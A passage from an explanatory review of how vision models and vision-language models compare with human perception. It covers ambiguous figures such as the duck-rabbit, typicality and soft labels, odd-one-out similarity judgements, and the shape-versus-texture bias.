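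For a visual anagram, the program makes two estimates at each step. It takes the upright picture with the prompt "drawing of a duck head", for example, and the same picture turned by 90 degrees with the prompt "drawing of a rabbit head". Then it turns the second estimate back, so that the two line up, and averages them. If x is the noisy picture, v₁ and v₂ are the two views, y₁ and y₂ are their prompts and ε is the generator's estimate of the noise, the program removes

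$$\tilde{\varepsilon} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v_1^{-1}\big(\varepsilon(v_1(x), y_1)\big) + v_2^{-1}\big(\varepsilon(v_2(x), y_2)\big)\right]$$

Because every step has to suit both views, the lines that remain tend to form part of a duck in one and part of a rabbit in the other. However, *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) notes that conflicts between the views can leave stiff, unnatural mixtures, especially with some of the faster generators.

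Takatsuki and colleagues made 100 duck-rabbits in this way and kept 50. They asked another model, GPT-5-nano, five times per view what animal the drawing showed, and accepted a picture if at least four answers were right for each view. This filter tested only whether a model recognised a duck at one end of the picture's rotation and a rabbit at the other, so it doesn't establish that people can see both animals at the angle in between, where most of the later measurements took place.

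### One animal at a time

Takatsuki and colleagues ran their main experiments on five models of the LLaVA family, which join CLIP's image network to a language model, and a few checks on four unrelated models. They used both the new pictures and a classic version of the duck-rabbit. The usual prompt was "List every animal in the image, each in one word." They made the answer begin with "I see a" and recorded how probable each possible next word was.

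With the classic drawing upright, all the LLaVA models gave the duck or "bird" a higher probability than the rabbit, and a slight rotation reversed this. For 37 to 44 of the 50 new pictures, depending on the model, the answer switched from one animal to the other at some angle, much as it does with people. The researchers also made control pictures in the same style with a duck and a rabbit side by side, and rotating these did not switch the answer.

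They also drew a small red circle on the classic drawing and moved it around. The circle made "rabbit" more probable when it was near the rabbit's mouth and "duck" more probable when it was near the beak, a pattern that resembled the map of where people look. This result depends on the model, however. All the LLaVA models share one version of CLIP, which other researchers had already found to respond to red circles. The match was less clear in two of the four unrelated models.

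The wording of the question also had an effect. Adding "It starts with 'r'." made the rabbit more probable, and in LLaVA-1.5-7B even "It's Easter." favoured the rabbit, as it did for people at the zoo. But "It's not Easter." didn't reverse the bias, so the parallel with people is limited. To test whether a model would name any animal it was given a hint about, the researchers gave the same hints with pictures that showed only the other animal. With a first-letter hint, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the hinted animal a probability of 0.23 to 0.43 on the ambiguous pictures, but only 0.03 to 0.05 on these controls. When a picture showed just a rabbit, the hint "d" mostly produced words like "deer", "dog" and "donkey". The hint therefore limited the choice of words, but "duck" became a likely answer only if the picture partly supported it.

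The models rarely named both animals in an ambiguous picture, even though the question invited a list. The researchers took the most probable continuations of "I see a" and added up the probability of those that named more than one animal. For the ambiguous pictures at the tipping angle, LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned about 10% of the probability to such answers, and the other LLaVA models assigned 0% to 3%. For the controls with two separate animals, the share was at least 98%. A general tendency to stop after one animal therefore doesn't explain the single answers to the ambiguous pictures.

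This is the closest match with people in any of these experiments. It also holds for the unrelated models, although the hint "There are two animals." weakened it. The share of answers naming both animals then rose to between 37% and 56% in the two LLaVA-1.5 models, and hardly changed in three others. Takatsuki and colleagues claim only that the models' reports resemble people's. They didn't ask about the parts of the drawing, so it is unclear whether a model that answers "duck" would also describe the long shapes as a bill.

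### Why only one?

People see one animal or the other because they take the drawing to be a single thing that can't be both. When asked how many objects the picture contains, all five LLaVA models answered "1" for the ambiguous pictures, with a probability of 0.88 to 0.99, and "2" for the two-animal controls, with about as high a probability. This suggests that the models are restricted in a similar way.

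A different kind of figure made the connection easier to see. In the raven-bear, one animal forms the figure and the other its background, so one could reasonably count two things. The LLaVA models disagreed about it:

| Model | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Share of answers naming both animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.18 | 0.66 | 51% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.35 | 0.60 | 43% |
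| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 45% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0% |

The models that firmly counted one object also named one animal. Five models are too few to prove much, and the third row doesn't quite fit the pattern, so Takatsuki and colleagues looked for a causal link inside the models. LLaVA's image network, a vision transformer, produces a list of numbers for each patch of the image, and the language model processes these lists together with the words of the question. The researchers replaced one list at a time with the corresponding list from a two-animal control. A few replacements raised the probability of both the answer "2" and the word "and" after the first animal. Counting and naming therefore seem to share part of the same mechanism. In Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B, though, some replacements affected the "and" without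 affecting the count, so counting can't fully explain the naming.

Similar methods showed how the picture and the hints affect the model's answer. One technique, the logit lens, converts a model's intermediate results into the word they would produce if processing stopped there. With the classic duck-rabbit, some patches gave "bird" and others gave "rabbit", so the model held evidence for both animals at once. When the researchers set one animal's patches to zero, the probability of that animal's name fell almost to nothing. Rotating the drawing or moving the red circle changed the balance between the two sets of patches, and the model's answer generally changed with it.

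The hint "It starts with 'r'." made "rabbit" a more likely word but hardly changed which parts of the picture the answer drew on. The researchers had expected hints to work by redirecting the model to different patches. In a transformer, each position in the text has a list of numbers called a query, which determines how much it draws on every other position, including the patches. The researchers replaced the queries with those from a run with the useless hint "It starts with 'x'." If the "r" hint worked by redirecting the model to the rabbit's patches, this should have removed most of its effect, but it removed only about 3%. Most of the hint's influence travelled within the language model, from the hinted letter to the place where the answer begins.

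This could be an important difference from people if hints and expectations really change what people see, as the experiment with the B and the 13 suggests.

### Where does the model settle on a reading?

Agate investigated the same question with another method and came to a bolder conclusion, that the model settles on a reading after the vision stage. The study used one model, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, and 83 bistable images, most of them from the two benchmarks. The model wrote 40 captions for each image, 3,320 in all, in response to neutral questions such as "What is in this image?". A second language model sorted the captions by the reading they expressed.

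For 38 images, the captions clearly favoured one reading. For ten others, at least 95% of the captions expressed neither. Captions for a Necker cube, for example, always called it "a wireframe drawing of a cube" or something similar. When Agate replaced the neutral question with "Is this an X or a Y?", the model chose a reading for all ten. It chose the same reading at least 70% of the time for seven of the images, and split its answers about evenly for the three Necker cubes. Agate concludes from this that the model had information about both readings all along. But the second question practically limits the model to two answers, and a model with no information about the cube's orientation could also split its answers evenly by guessing.

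The stronger evidence comes from inside the model. Agate trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activity of a layer as a combination of a few features chosen from a large dictionary, in this case 32 features at a time out of 65,536. The layer was the one from which LLaVA takes its information about the image. Using unambiguous pictures, Agate then found 15 features that separated ducks from rabbits by responding to ducks, and 15 that did so by responding to rabbits, and repeated this for the other figures. In 50 of 69 bistable images, both sets of features were active together:

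| Figure | Both sets active |
|---|---|
| duck-rabbit | 12 of 12 |
| Necker cube | 13 of 14 |
| young or old woman | 7 of 8 |
| hidden face | 10 of 15 |
| faces or vase | 7 of 16 |
| Schroeder stairs | 1 of 4 |

Agate counted the duck features as "active" if they responded more strongly to a picture than they did to the median rabbit picture. Up to half of the plain rabbit pictures also pass that test. Those pictures would normally pass the test for rabbit features too, so we should expect up to half of unambiguous pictures to count as having both readings. The share that does is far above half for the duck-rabbits and Necker cubes, but not for the vases, and it is only a little above half for the hidden faces.

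Agate then tried to change the captions by adding one reading's features to the layer at increasing strengths, a method called steering. For the duck-rabbits, steering towards the rabbit produced rabbit captions for 4 of 12 images at the highest strength, compared with 2 of 12 at the lowest. For the hidden faces, steering raised the share of captions that mentioned the face from 30% to 60%. When steering in the opposite direction, the share started and ended at 50%. For the seven images of the young or old woman, no caption described her as young or old at any strength in either direction, although the added features changed how her hair and hat were described.

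Agate concludes from this that the image network holds both readings and that the language model commits to one, or declines to. By the study's own counts, forced answers split evenly only for the three Necker cubes, which Agate didn't steer. Most of the young-or-old pictures leaned clearly one way, although the abstract presents the young or old woman as the case where answers split evenly. The failure with the woman also has a simpler explanation, which is that captions often don't mention age. Panagopoulou and colleagues had already found that few models commented on age for the same figure. If the model usually writes "a woman", we can't tell from its captions which woman the image network represented.

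Steering can also fail because the 15 features aren't the ones that matter. Agate cites research in which only about 10% to 15% of such features in CLIP could reliably steer anything. The study covers one model and one trained dictionary of features. Agate also leaves two obvious controls for later: steering with randomly chosen features, and repeating the analysis with the labels of the two readings shuffled. Without them, the rise from two rabbit captions to four is hard to interpret.

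Takatsuki and colleagues' results support part of Agate's claim, since they too found evidence for both animals on the image side and a strong influence of the language model. But in their experiments the picture often determined the answer, because a small rotation shifted the balance of patches before any word was chosen. So the image network seems to supply unequal support for two readings, which the language model turns into one answer. The evidence for this comes mostly from models that share CLIP's image network, so the two studies are less independent than they look.

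### Asking again

Agate's 40 captions per image sometimes include both readings, but the changes from one caption to the next are unlike a person's switches. LLaVA processes the picture once and then draws words at random according to their probabilities. If "duck" has a probability of 0.7, ten separate captions will contain about seven ducks and three rabbits, in no particular order, and no caption influences the next. A person's current reading depends on the earlier ones. It lasts a while and then gives way, possibly because the nerve connections tire, and the same reading may persist if the picture disappears and returns.

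Takatsuki and colleagues point out that a new prompt (such as "look again"), a longer chain of reasoning or a more random choice of words can change a model's answer without changing its representation of the picture. They regard such a change as a re-evaluation or a different random draw, rather than a switch between two ways of seeing the picture.

They suggest two better tests. One is to turn the drawing gradually clockwise and then anticlockwise within one session, and see whether the answer changes at a different angle each time. If it did, the earlier reading would have influenced the later one. The other test needs a model that can select parts of the picture to crop or zoom into, as DeepEyes does. The visual information such a model receives can change while the drawing stays the same, so a change of reading could begin with that information.

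Both tests would also be worth running on the leading models of 2026. The models that Panagopoulou, Takatsuki and Agate studied have at most 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and several date from 2023. When Takatsuki and colleagues asked for a general description of the duck-rabbit, none of their models recognised it as an illusion. A larger model is more likely to know the drawing and name both animals straight away. A newly made visual anagram would then be a much better test, provided people had first confirmed that they could see it both ways.

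## Are the categories alike inside: typical members, similar kinds and doubtful cases?

Most people would call a golden retriever a better example of a dog than a hairless Chihuahua, and they think of cats as closer to dogs than to lorries. Ambiguous drawings are rare, but people can also disagree about ordinary animals when a photograph is tiny or blurred, with some saying "cat" and others "dog". Psychologists call categories with these features graded. A classifier could label every clear photograph correctly and still have categories that are organised quite differently from people's.

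### Typical members

How typical a thing is affects how quickly people categorise it and how easily they learn what it is. Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) asked in *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* whether networks trained only on labels had also learned typicality. They chose eight ImageNet categories, including bananas, pillows and teapots, and found 16 new photographs for each. Thirty people rated how well each picture fitted their idea of the category. The researchers used the network's score for the category as its typicality rating, and it made little difference whether they took the score before or after softmax.

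They then compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean that people and network put the pictures in the same order, and 0 that the orders were unrelated. The three convolutional networks had average correlations with people of between 0.63 and 0.67, while the correlation between two halves of the human group was 0.92. An older computer-vision method based on simple local features reached only 0.28, so a large set of photographs isn't enough by itself to produce human-like typicality rankings. The networks' agreement with people rose from layer to layer. But agreement varied a lot between categories, and for teapots it was only 0.07 to 0.38. GoogLeNet, the best of the three at naming objects, was no better than the others at predicting typicality.

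Some of the disagreements have plausible explanations. People rated spotless yellow bananas as most typical, while one network rated a greenish plantain and a spotted banana about as highly. Lake and colleagues suggest that people compare bananas with an ideal that few real bananas match. People also rated bed pillows as more typical than decorative sofa pillows, while the network did the opposite. ImageNet's training pictures contain surprisingly few bed pillows, so this difference may come from the pictures rather than from how the network judges typicality.

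Psychologists have since used network features to test theories of categorisation. In some theories, people compare a new item with an average member of the category, and in others they compare it with remembered examples. Theories based on remembered examples had usually done better in earlier work, but both kinds can predict people's choices well when they use network features of natural photographs.

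### When people disagree about a picture

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected soft labels for photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories, such as cat, dog, ship and truck. The pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, which helped because people rarely disagree about sharp ones. The researchers asked 2,571 online workers to choose one of the ten labels for each of 200 pictures, and excluded 14 workers who did badly on obvious ones. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 judgements, or about 51 for each of 10,000 images.

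To compare a model's outputs with the human split for an image, Peterson and colleagues used cross-entropy. If p is the share of people who chose category c, and q is the model's output for it, the cross-entropy is

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_c p_c \ln q_c$$

Suppose 60% of people call a blurred picture a cat and 40% call it a dog. Model A outputs 0.99 for cat and 0.01 for dog, and model B outputs 0.65 and 0.35. The cross-entropy between people's answers and the model's outputs, using natural logarithms, is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 4.61, or about 1.85, for A. For B, it is 0.6 × 0.43 + 0.4 × 1.05, or about 0.68.

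| | Cat | Dog | Error if the only label is "cat" | Cross-entropy against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | 0.40 | | 0.67 (lowest possible) |
| Model A | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

Both models give the majority's answer, so they are equally accurate on this picture, but B's probabilities match the split in people's answers almost perfectly. Ordinary training uses only the label "cat", so it gives B a much larger error than A and pushes a network like B towards A's near-certainty.

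Peterson and colleagues found this overconfidence in real networks. VGG, a convolutional network, had an average cross-entropy of 0.71 against the human splits after training on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels. Further training reduced it to 0.54 with ordinary labels and 0.34 with the human splits.

Any method that makes a network less certain might help, so the researchers also tried mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels. For VGG this gave 0.47, clearly worse than the human splits. But for another network, DenseNet, further training on ordinary labels gave 0.59, mixup gave 0.36 and the human splits gave 0.32. Most of DenseNet's improvement was therefore possible without human judgements. Using one average split for a whole category worked less well than using each picture's own split, which shows whether a particular cat looks like a dog.

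Soft labels also raised the networks' average accuracy slightly, from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a harder set in which, for example, a zebra counted as a horse. The networks became much less confident when they were wrong, but only slightly less confident when they were right.

A network can come closer to the way people's answers split without training on those splits. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same design on mixtures of two tasks, predicting the label from the picture and modelling which pictures are likely to occur. The best match with CIFAR-10H came when the second task had a weight of 0.8 out of 1. Networks trained only on labels usually gave the most common human answer but understated the doubt, while those trained only on modelling pictures lost too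 much of the distinction between categories. The overconfidence of ordinary classifiers therefore seems to come partly from the task they train on. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that people disagree more about unusual pictures.

When people split over how to label an image, the split doesn't show how sure any one of them was. A 60/40 split could come from 60 people who clearly saw a cat and 40 who clearly saw a dog, or from 100 people who were all guessing. A model that matches the split therefore matches the group, but may not resemble any individual in it.

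### Which things belong together

In the odd-one-out task, people see three pictures and choose the one that belongs least with the others. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people choose the starfish, but most vision models choose the cat, apparently because of superficial features such as texture and background colour.

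A classifier has no output for "odd one out", so researchers work out its choice from its features, the list of numbers it produces for each picture. They calculate how similar the lists are for each pair of the three pictures, and count the picture left out of the most similar pair as the network's choice. Random guessing would match people's choices a third of the time.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, made a version of the task, called Levels, that tests judgements at three levels of abstraction. Some sets of pictures came from broadly different categories, some required fine distinctions within one category, and some tested whether the boundary between categories was in the right place. The table shows how often each choice matched the majority of people:

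| Type of judgement | One person | Models before retraining | Models after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| broadly different categories | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| within one category | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| category boundary | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

The lowest figure in the first row is barely better than guessing and is from ViT-B, a vision transformer that is a pure classifier. But pure classifiers did about as well as people at category boundaries. This is to be expected from their training, which separates each label from all the others and treats related and unrelated labels alike. The 57.4% is from DINOv2, a network that learned from pictures without labels.

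Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two vision-language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did about as well as the better vision models before retraining, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the retrained ones. Learning from text was therefore not enough to close the gap, although newer vision-language models might do better.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, analysed 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices and 20 million from VGG-16, a pure classifier, to find a small set of properties that could predict each. They found 68 for people and 70 for the network. Two experts judged that most of the human properties concerned what a thing is or what it is for, such as being food, while more of the network's were visual, such as being round, green or stringy, or mixed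 the two. Four other networks showed a similar pattern. VGG-16 had some properties of the human type, but relied on appearance more than people do.

The networks may still contain the information people use. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), an earlier study of the same task, found that a linear transformation of a network's features, which stretches and recombines them without changing the network, greatly increased its agreement with people. The improvement held for objects that were not used to fit the transformation. Much of the relevant information was therefore already in the features, but was wrongly weighted.

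Muttenthaler and colleagues changed the networks themselves. They started with a large model trained on images and text, and fitted a transformation of this type to human odd-one-out choices. The resulting model, which they call the teacher, matched people's choices 61.7% of the time on a test where the human ceiling was 66.7%. They then used the teacher to judge millions of new sets of ImageNet pictures, and trained other networks on its judgements, including its confidence in each pair, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

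Before retraining, ViT-B represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, which share their colours, textures or backgrounds. Retraining moved them closer to other animals. Pictures from the same basic-level category generally moved together, and pictures from different broad groups moved apart. The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. On broadly different categories, its correlation with how long people took to choose rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 to about 0.5.

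Retraining also improved the networks' ordinary classification. When they had to learn categories from one example each, it improved 32 of 40 results. A network that groups lizards with other animals can learn "animal" from a picture of a lizard without including ferns in the category. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

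In the preprint of the same paper, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) explain that they calculated the human figure of 61.9% by comparing each of the 473 participants with the majority of the others. One person's answers include personal quirks, while the teacher model had learned from the pooled choices of many people, so the retrained networks' scores above 61.9% don't make them more human than people.

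Some of the networks' hierarchy also came from the training procedure. The researchers grouped the pictures into broad clusters using the teacher's features, and always took two pictures from one cluster and the third from another, although Lampinen and Greff write that the networks learned the hierarchy without explicit supervision. The improvement in classification is better evidence that the new organisation is useful, because those tests didn't involve human judgements of similarity.

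### Mistakes that go one way

The similarity score in these experiments is the same whether one compares the fox with the cat or the cat with the fox, but people's judgements sometimes depend on the order. People judge an ellipse to be more like a circle than a circle is like an ellipse, and a robin to be more like a bird than a bird is like a robin. Psychologists explain this partly by typicality, since people tend to compare the less typical thing with the more typical one.

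Mistakes can be uneven in the same way. Suppose an observer calls 20 of 100 blurred cats dogs, but only 5 of 100 blurred dogs cats. The difference is 15 percentage points, and a count of total errors would not show it. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) looked for such differences in about 83,000 human judgements of distorted photographs and in networks' answers to the same kinds of pictures. The 16 categories made 120 pairs that an observer could confuse.

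On average, people's confusions were uneven for 71% of the pairs, but the difference within an uneven pair was only about 4 percentage points. The networks' confusions were uneven for fewer pairs (54%), but the difference was much larger, at 14 points. The wrong label behind most of the networks' mistakes often changed with the type of distortion.

The difference in strength is more convincing than the difference in the number of pairs. Caglar and colleagues counted a pair as uneven if the two error rates differed at all, so the count includes chance differences and tends to be higher for an observer with more trials or more varied errors. But the average strength for every person was between 2.4 and 4.3 points, compared with 12.1 to 15.4 for the standard networks and a group trained on distorted pictures.

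Other networks, trained on one type of distortion or on several kinds of noise, had tendencies even weaker than people's, at 2.5 to 3 points, but still had fewer uneven pairs. An overall score that combined the two measures therefore made them look human even though their pattern of mistakes was different. Fifteen newer systems, including CLIP and others that score well on error consistency, also differed from people in both respects.

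Caglar and colleagues interpret the human pattern as sensitivity to many degrees of likeness, and the networks' pattern as a collapse into a few dominant categories. But uneven mistakes can also come from a habit of giving the same answer when unsure. Someone who says "dog" whenever a picture is too noisy to make out will mistake many things for dogs without finding them doglike. People's most common wrong answer changed less from one distortion to another than the networks' did, so such a habit could explain some of the human pattern.

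### Does a vision-language model register doubt?

One way to measure a vision-language model's doubt is to ask it the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and see how much the answers vary. Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, show that this method can fail. In one example, the model answers "pouch" every time, although the correct answer is "bag". When the researchers alter the image slightly, its answers include "pouch", "bag" and "pocket", so the steady answer had depended on details of the original image.

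They tested this more systematically with Qwen2.5-VL, using the pictures it got wrong from a set of misleading ones. They used the logit lens, which converts intermediate results into words, to measure how concentrated the word predictions were at each image patch, and averaged over the patches. When the predictions were concentrated, the model's repeated answers varied little, even though they were wrong. Small changes to the image made the answers vary more.

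Rewording the question also changes the answers, but these differences are less informative about the picture. Huy and colleagues combined several wordings of the question with several altered versions of each image, then grouped the answers by meaning. In all four models they tested, the groups matched the wording more closely than the image. The researchers therefore keep the question fixed, alter only the image, and measure uncertainty by how much the answers vary in meaning.

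This measure may help a user spot unreliable answers, but it doesn't establish that the model registers the ambiguity, because an answer that changes with a slight alteration could simply be unstable. A low average uncertainty across patches also doesn't mean that the model has found only one reading. In the duck-rabbit experiments, the model classified some patches as "bird" and others as "rabbit". If it were confident about every patch, the average uncertainty would be low even though the classifications disagreed.

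Huy and colleagues also treat wrong answers as a sign of ambiguity, without checking whether people disagree about the same pictures. A collection like CIFAR-10H would allow a more direct test. If a model's uncertainty resembles people's, its answers should vary most on the pictures people disagree about most.

### Mistakes or disagreements with the label?

A pouch is a kind of small bag, so "pouch" may not have been a mistake. The same objection applies to much of the research on classifiers. If a photograph shows a cat beside a flowerpot and its ImageNet label is "flowerpot", a network that answers "cat" is marked wrong for an answer most people would accept. ImageNet's organisers found very few wrong labels when they rechecked a sample, but an image can have more than one correct label. Peterson and colleagues call the single "true" label a useful simplification that introduces a bias,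 and point out that the categories in large modern datasets may overlap.

This is a good reason to distrust small differences in accuracy, but it weakens the comparisons with people less. The typicality ratings, the soft labels and the odd-one-out choices all use human judgements as the standard, so a network isn't penalised for disagreeing with an official label. Bad labels can still affect what the network learned, as the shortage of bed pillows may have done. Caglar and colleagues' study did use official labels to determine what counted as a mistake, but it did so for both people and networks, so faulty labels alone would not easily explain why the networks' mistakes were so much more one-sided.

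Soft labels are a partial remedy because they preserve disagreement that a single label hides. But they can't distinguish a blurred animal that might be a cat or a dog from a clear photograph of a cat and a dog together. Both could produce a 60/40 split, even though every answer is correct for the clear photograph and at least some are wrong for the blurred animal. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to let people choose more than one label, which the workers who labelled images for CIFAR-10H could not do.

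## Do classifiers go by shape, as people do, or by texture?

Young children who learn a name for an unfamiliar object mostly extend it to other objects of the same shape, a preference psychologists call the shape bias. Landau, Smith and Jones (1988), in *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning*, gave an object a made-up name and asked two-year-olds, three-year-olds and adults which other objects had the same name. All three groups gave more weight to shape than to size or texture, and adults did so most strongly. The young children's preference for shape was much stronger when they were extending a name than when they were only grouping similar objects.

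The network that grouped lizards with plants of similar colour and texture seems to have relied on these more than on shape. But shape and texture usually go together in photographs, since things shaped like cats also have fur. To find out which one an observer goes by, researchers have to separate them.

### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. Their best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. People still call it a cat, but the top output of the convolutional network ResNet-50 was 0.64 for "Indian elephant", followed by a kind of lemur and a black swan. For the original photograph, the network's top output was 0.71 for "tabby cat".

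The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as a patch of fur or many bottles side by side. They used only pictures that all four networks in the experiment could already classify. A method called style transfer then combined an object with a texture. It adjusts the pixels of a new picture until a trained network produces roughly the same features for it as for the cat, at the same positions, which keeps the cat's outline in place. From the elephant skin, the new picture has to match only how strongly features occur together. If $F_{ik}$ is the strength of feature i at position k, the quantity to match is

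$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

Because the sum runs over all positions, it doesn't record where anything was. The new picture has the elephant's wrinkles but not its outline.

People saw each of 1,280 such images for 300 milliseconds and then clicked one of 16 category icons. They had read beforehand that there was no right or wrong answer. Of their answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

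To test whether the training pictures were responsible for the reliance on texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. They checked this with BagNet, the network limited to small patches. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, it had the right label among its top five for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10% of the repainted ones, even after training on them. Training ResNet-50 on the repainted pictures instead of the ordinary ones raised its share of shape decisions from 22% to 81%. It also had the right label among its top five for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, without having trained on any. The same design can therefore learn to go by shape, although ordinary ImageNet photographs don't require it to.

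### Pieces of an outline

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar experiment. The researchers filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of something else, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, and showed them to the network VGG-19. The network's top answer was the shape's category for 5 pictures and the texture's for 4, so it usually recognised neither. When the researchers compared only its outputs for those two categories, the texture's was higher for 23 of the 40 pictures. The shape's was higher for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. The group's later paper, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, says that networks classified such pictures by texture, but the original figures are less clear.

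Their last experiment is more informative, because it separated overall shape from local contour. They took silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly and rearranged the parts, which destroyed the overall shape but kept many of the local edges. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. They then altered the local contour and kept the overall shape. People had no difficulty with these pictures, but the networks could no longer classify them. Baker and colleagues conclude that the networks could use short stretches of outline but not the shape of the whole object. If so, a network could classify images without using texture and still not use shape as people do.

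### What the score leaves out

The share of shape decisions in the cue-conflict experiment became a standard score for comparing models, under the name shape bias. If $n_s$ is the number of images for which the model gives the shape's category and $n_t$ the number for which it gives the texture's, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match the image's shape or its texture. Suppose a network is shown 1,000 cue-conflict images and gives the shape's category for 90, the texture's for 10, and a wrong answer for the other 900. Its shape bias is 90/100, or 0.9, which is close to the human score. A second network gives the shape's category for 450 images, the texture's for 450, and a wrong answer for 100. Its shape bias is only 0.5, although it identified five times as many shapes.

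This flaw affects real comparisons. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) stored the weights of several networks with less and less precision, down to 2 bits each. The networks got worse at recognising both shapes and textures, yet their shape bias rose. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) show in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that blurring images before a network receives them also raises its shape bias.

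A network's shape bias also depends on which labels it can choose from. Kim and colleagues averaged the results of many convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. When the networks could choose only from a short list of categories, they gave the shape's category for 20% of the images and the texture's for 30%. With ImageNet's full list, the figures were 4% and 21%. These averages give a shape bias (shape answers divided by shape and texture answers combined) of 0.40 with the short list and 0.16 with the full one.

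Some of the human score of 96% may reflect unclear textures rather than a preference for shape, because people can't choose the texture's category if they can't tell what the texture is. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify either the shapes or the textures in cue-conflict images, and measured how well they agreed on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. Still, people's preference was far stronger than the networks', and unclear textures are unlikely to explain all of it.

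### Larger models and different instructions

Later models have a much higher shape bias than ResNet-50. The version of CLIP that many vision-language models use as their image network scores about 60%, and some classifiers built from image generators exceed the human score. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models that write their answers, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. When the models chose from a list of categories, their shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, with an average of 62%. When they described the image freely, the average was 64%. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the leading models of 2026 may well have different scores.

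The wording of the question affected how often models chose shape over texture. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify either the shape or the texture, and also had a language model search for prompts that would raise or lower the shape bias. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. Prompts for texture usually had more effect than prompts for shape. Instructions have a limited effect on people too. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape and identify the texture, their share of shape decisions fell from 96% to about 70%.

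The title of Gavrikov and colleagues' paper suggests that language changes how a model sees, but the experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The three models they examined more closely gave nearly all the probability to a single answer. LLaVA-NeXT 7B had the shape's category and the texture's category as its two most probable answers for only 17.7% of the images. The image network seems to have passed on information about both shape and texture, and the language model seems to have settled on one. Asking for the texture may only change which of the two the model reports. The hint "It starts with 'r'." worked in much the same way for the duck-rabbit, with most of its effect occurring within the language model.

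### Taking one cue away

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that convolutional networks ever preferred texture. They make three criticisms of the cue-conflict experiment. The elephant skin includes colour and bits of outline, so it isn't pure texture. Style transfer also spreads the skin over the background, so the picture contains more texture than shape. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have prompted them to answer by shape.

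The second criticism has independent support. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 models on cue-conflict images with the same shapes as before but no texture in the background. Shape bias rose substantially across the models. For ordinary networks, clearing the background raised shape bias about as much as training on restyled pictures did.

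Burgert and colleagues avoid the conflict altogether. They took 800 ordinary photographs in 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time. To disrupt shape, they cut a picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A 3 by 3 grid mainly destroys the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and to remove colour they made the picture grey. Twenty people saw the pictures for 200 milliseconds and chose from written names instead of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept:

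| | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
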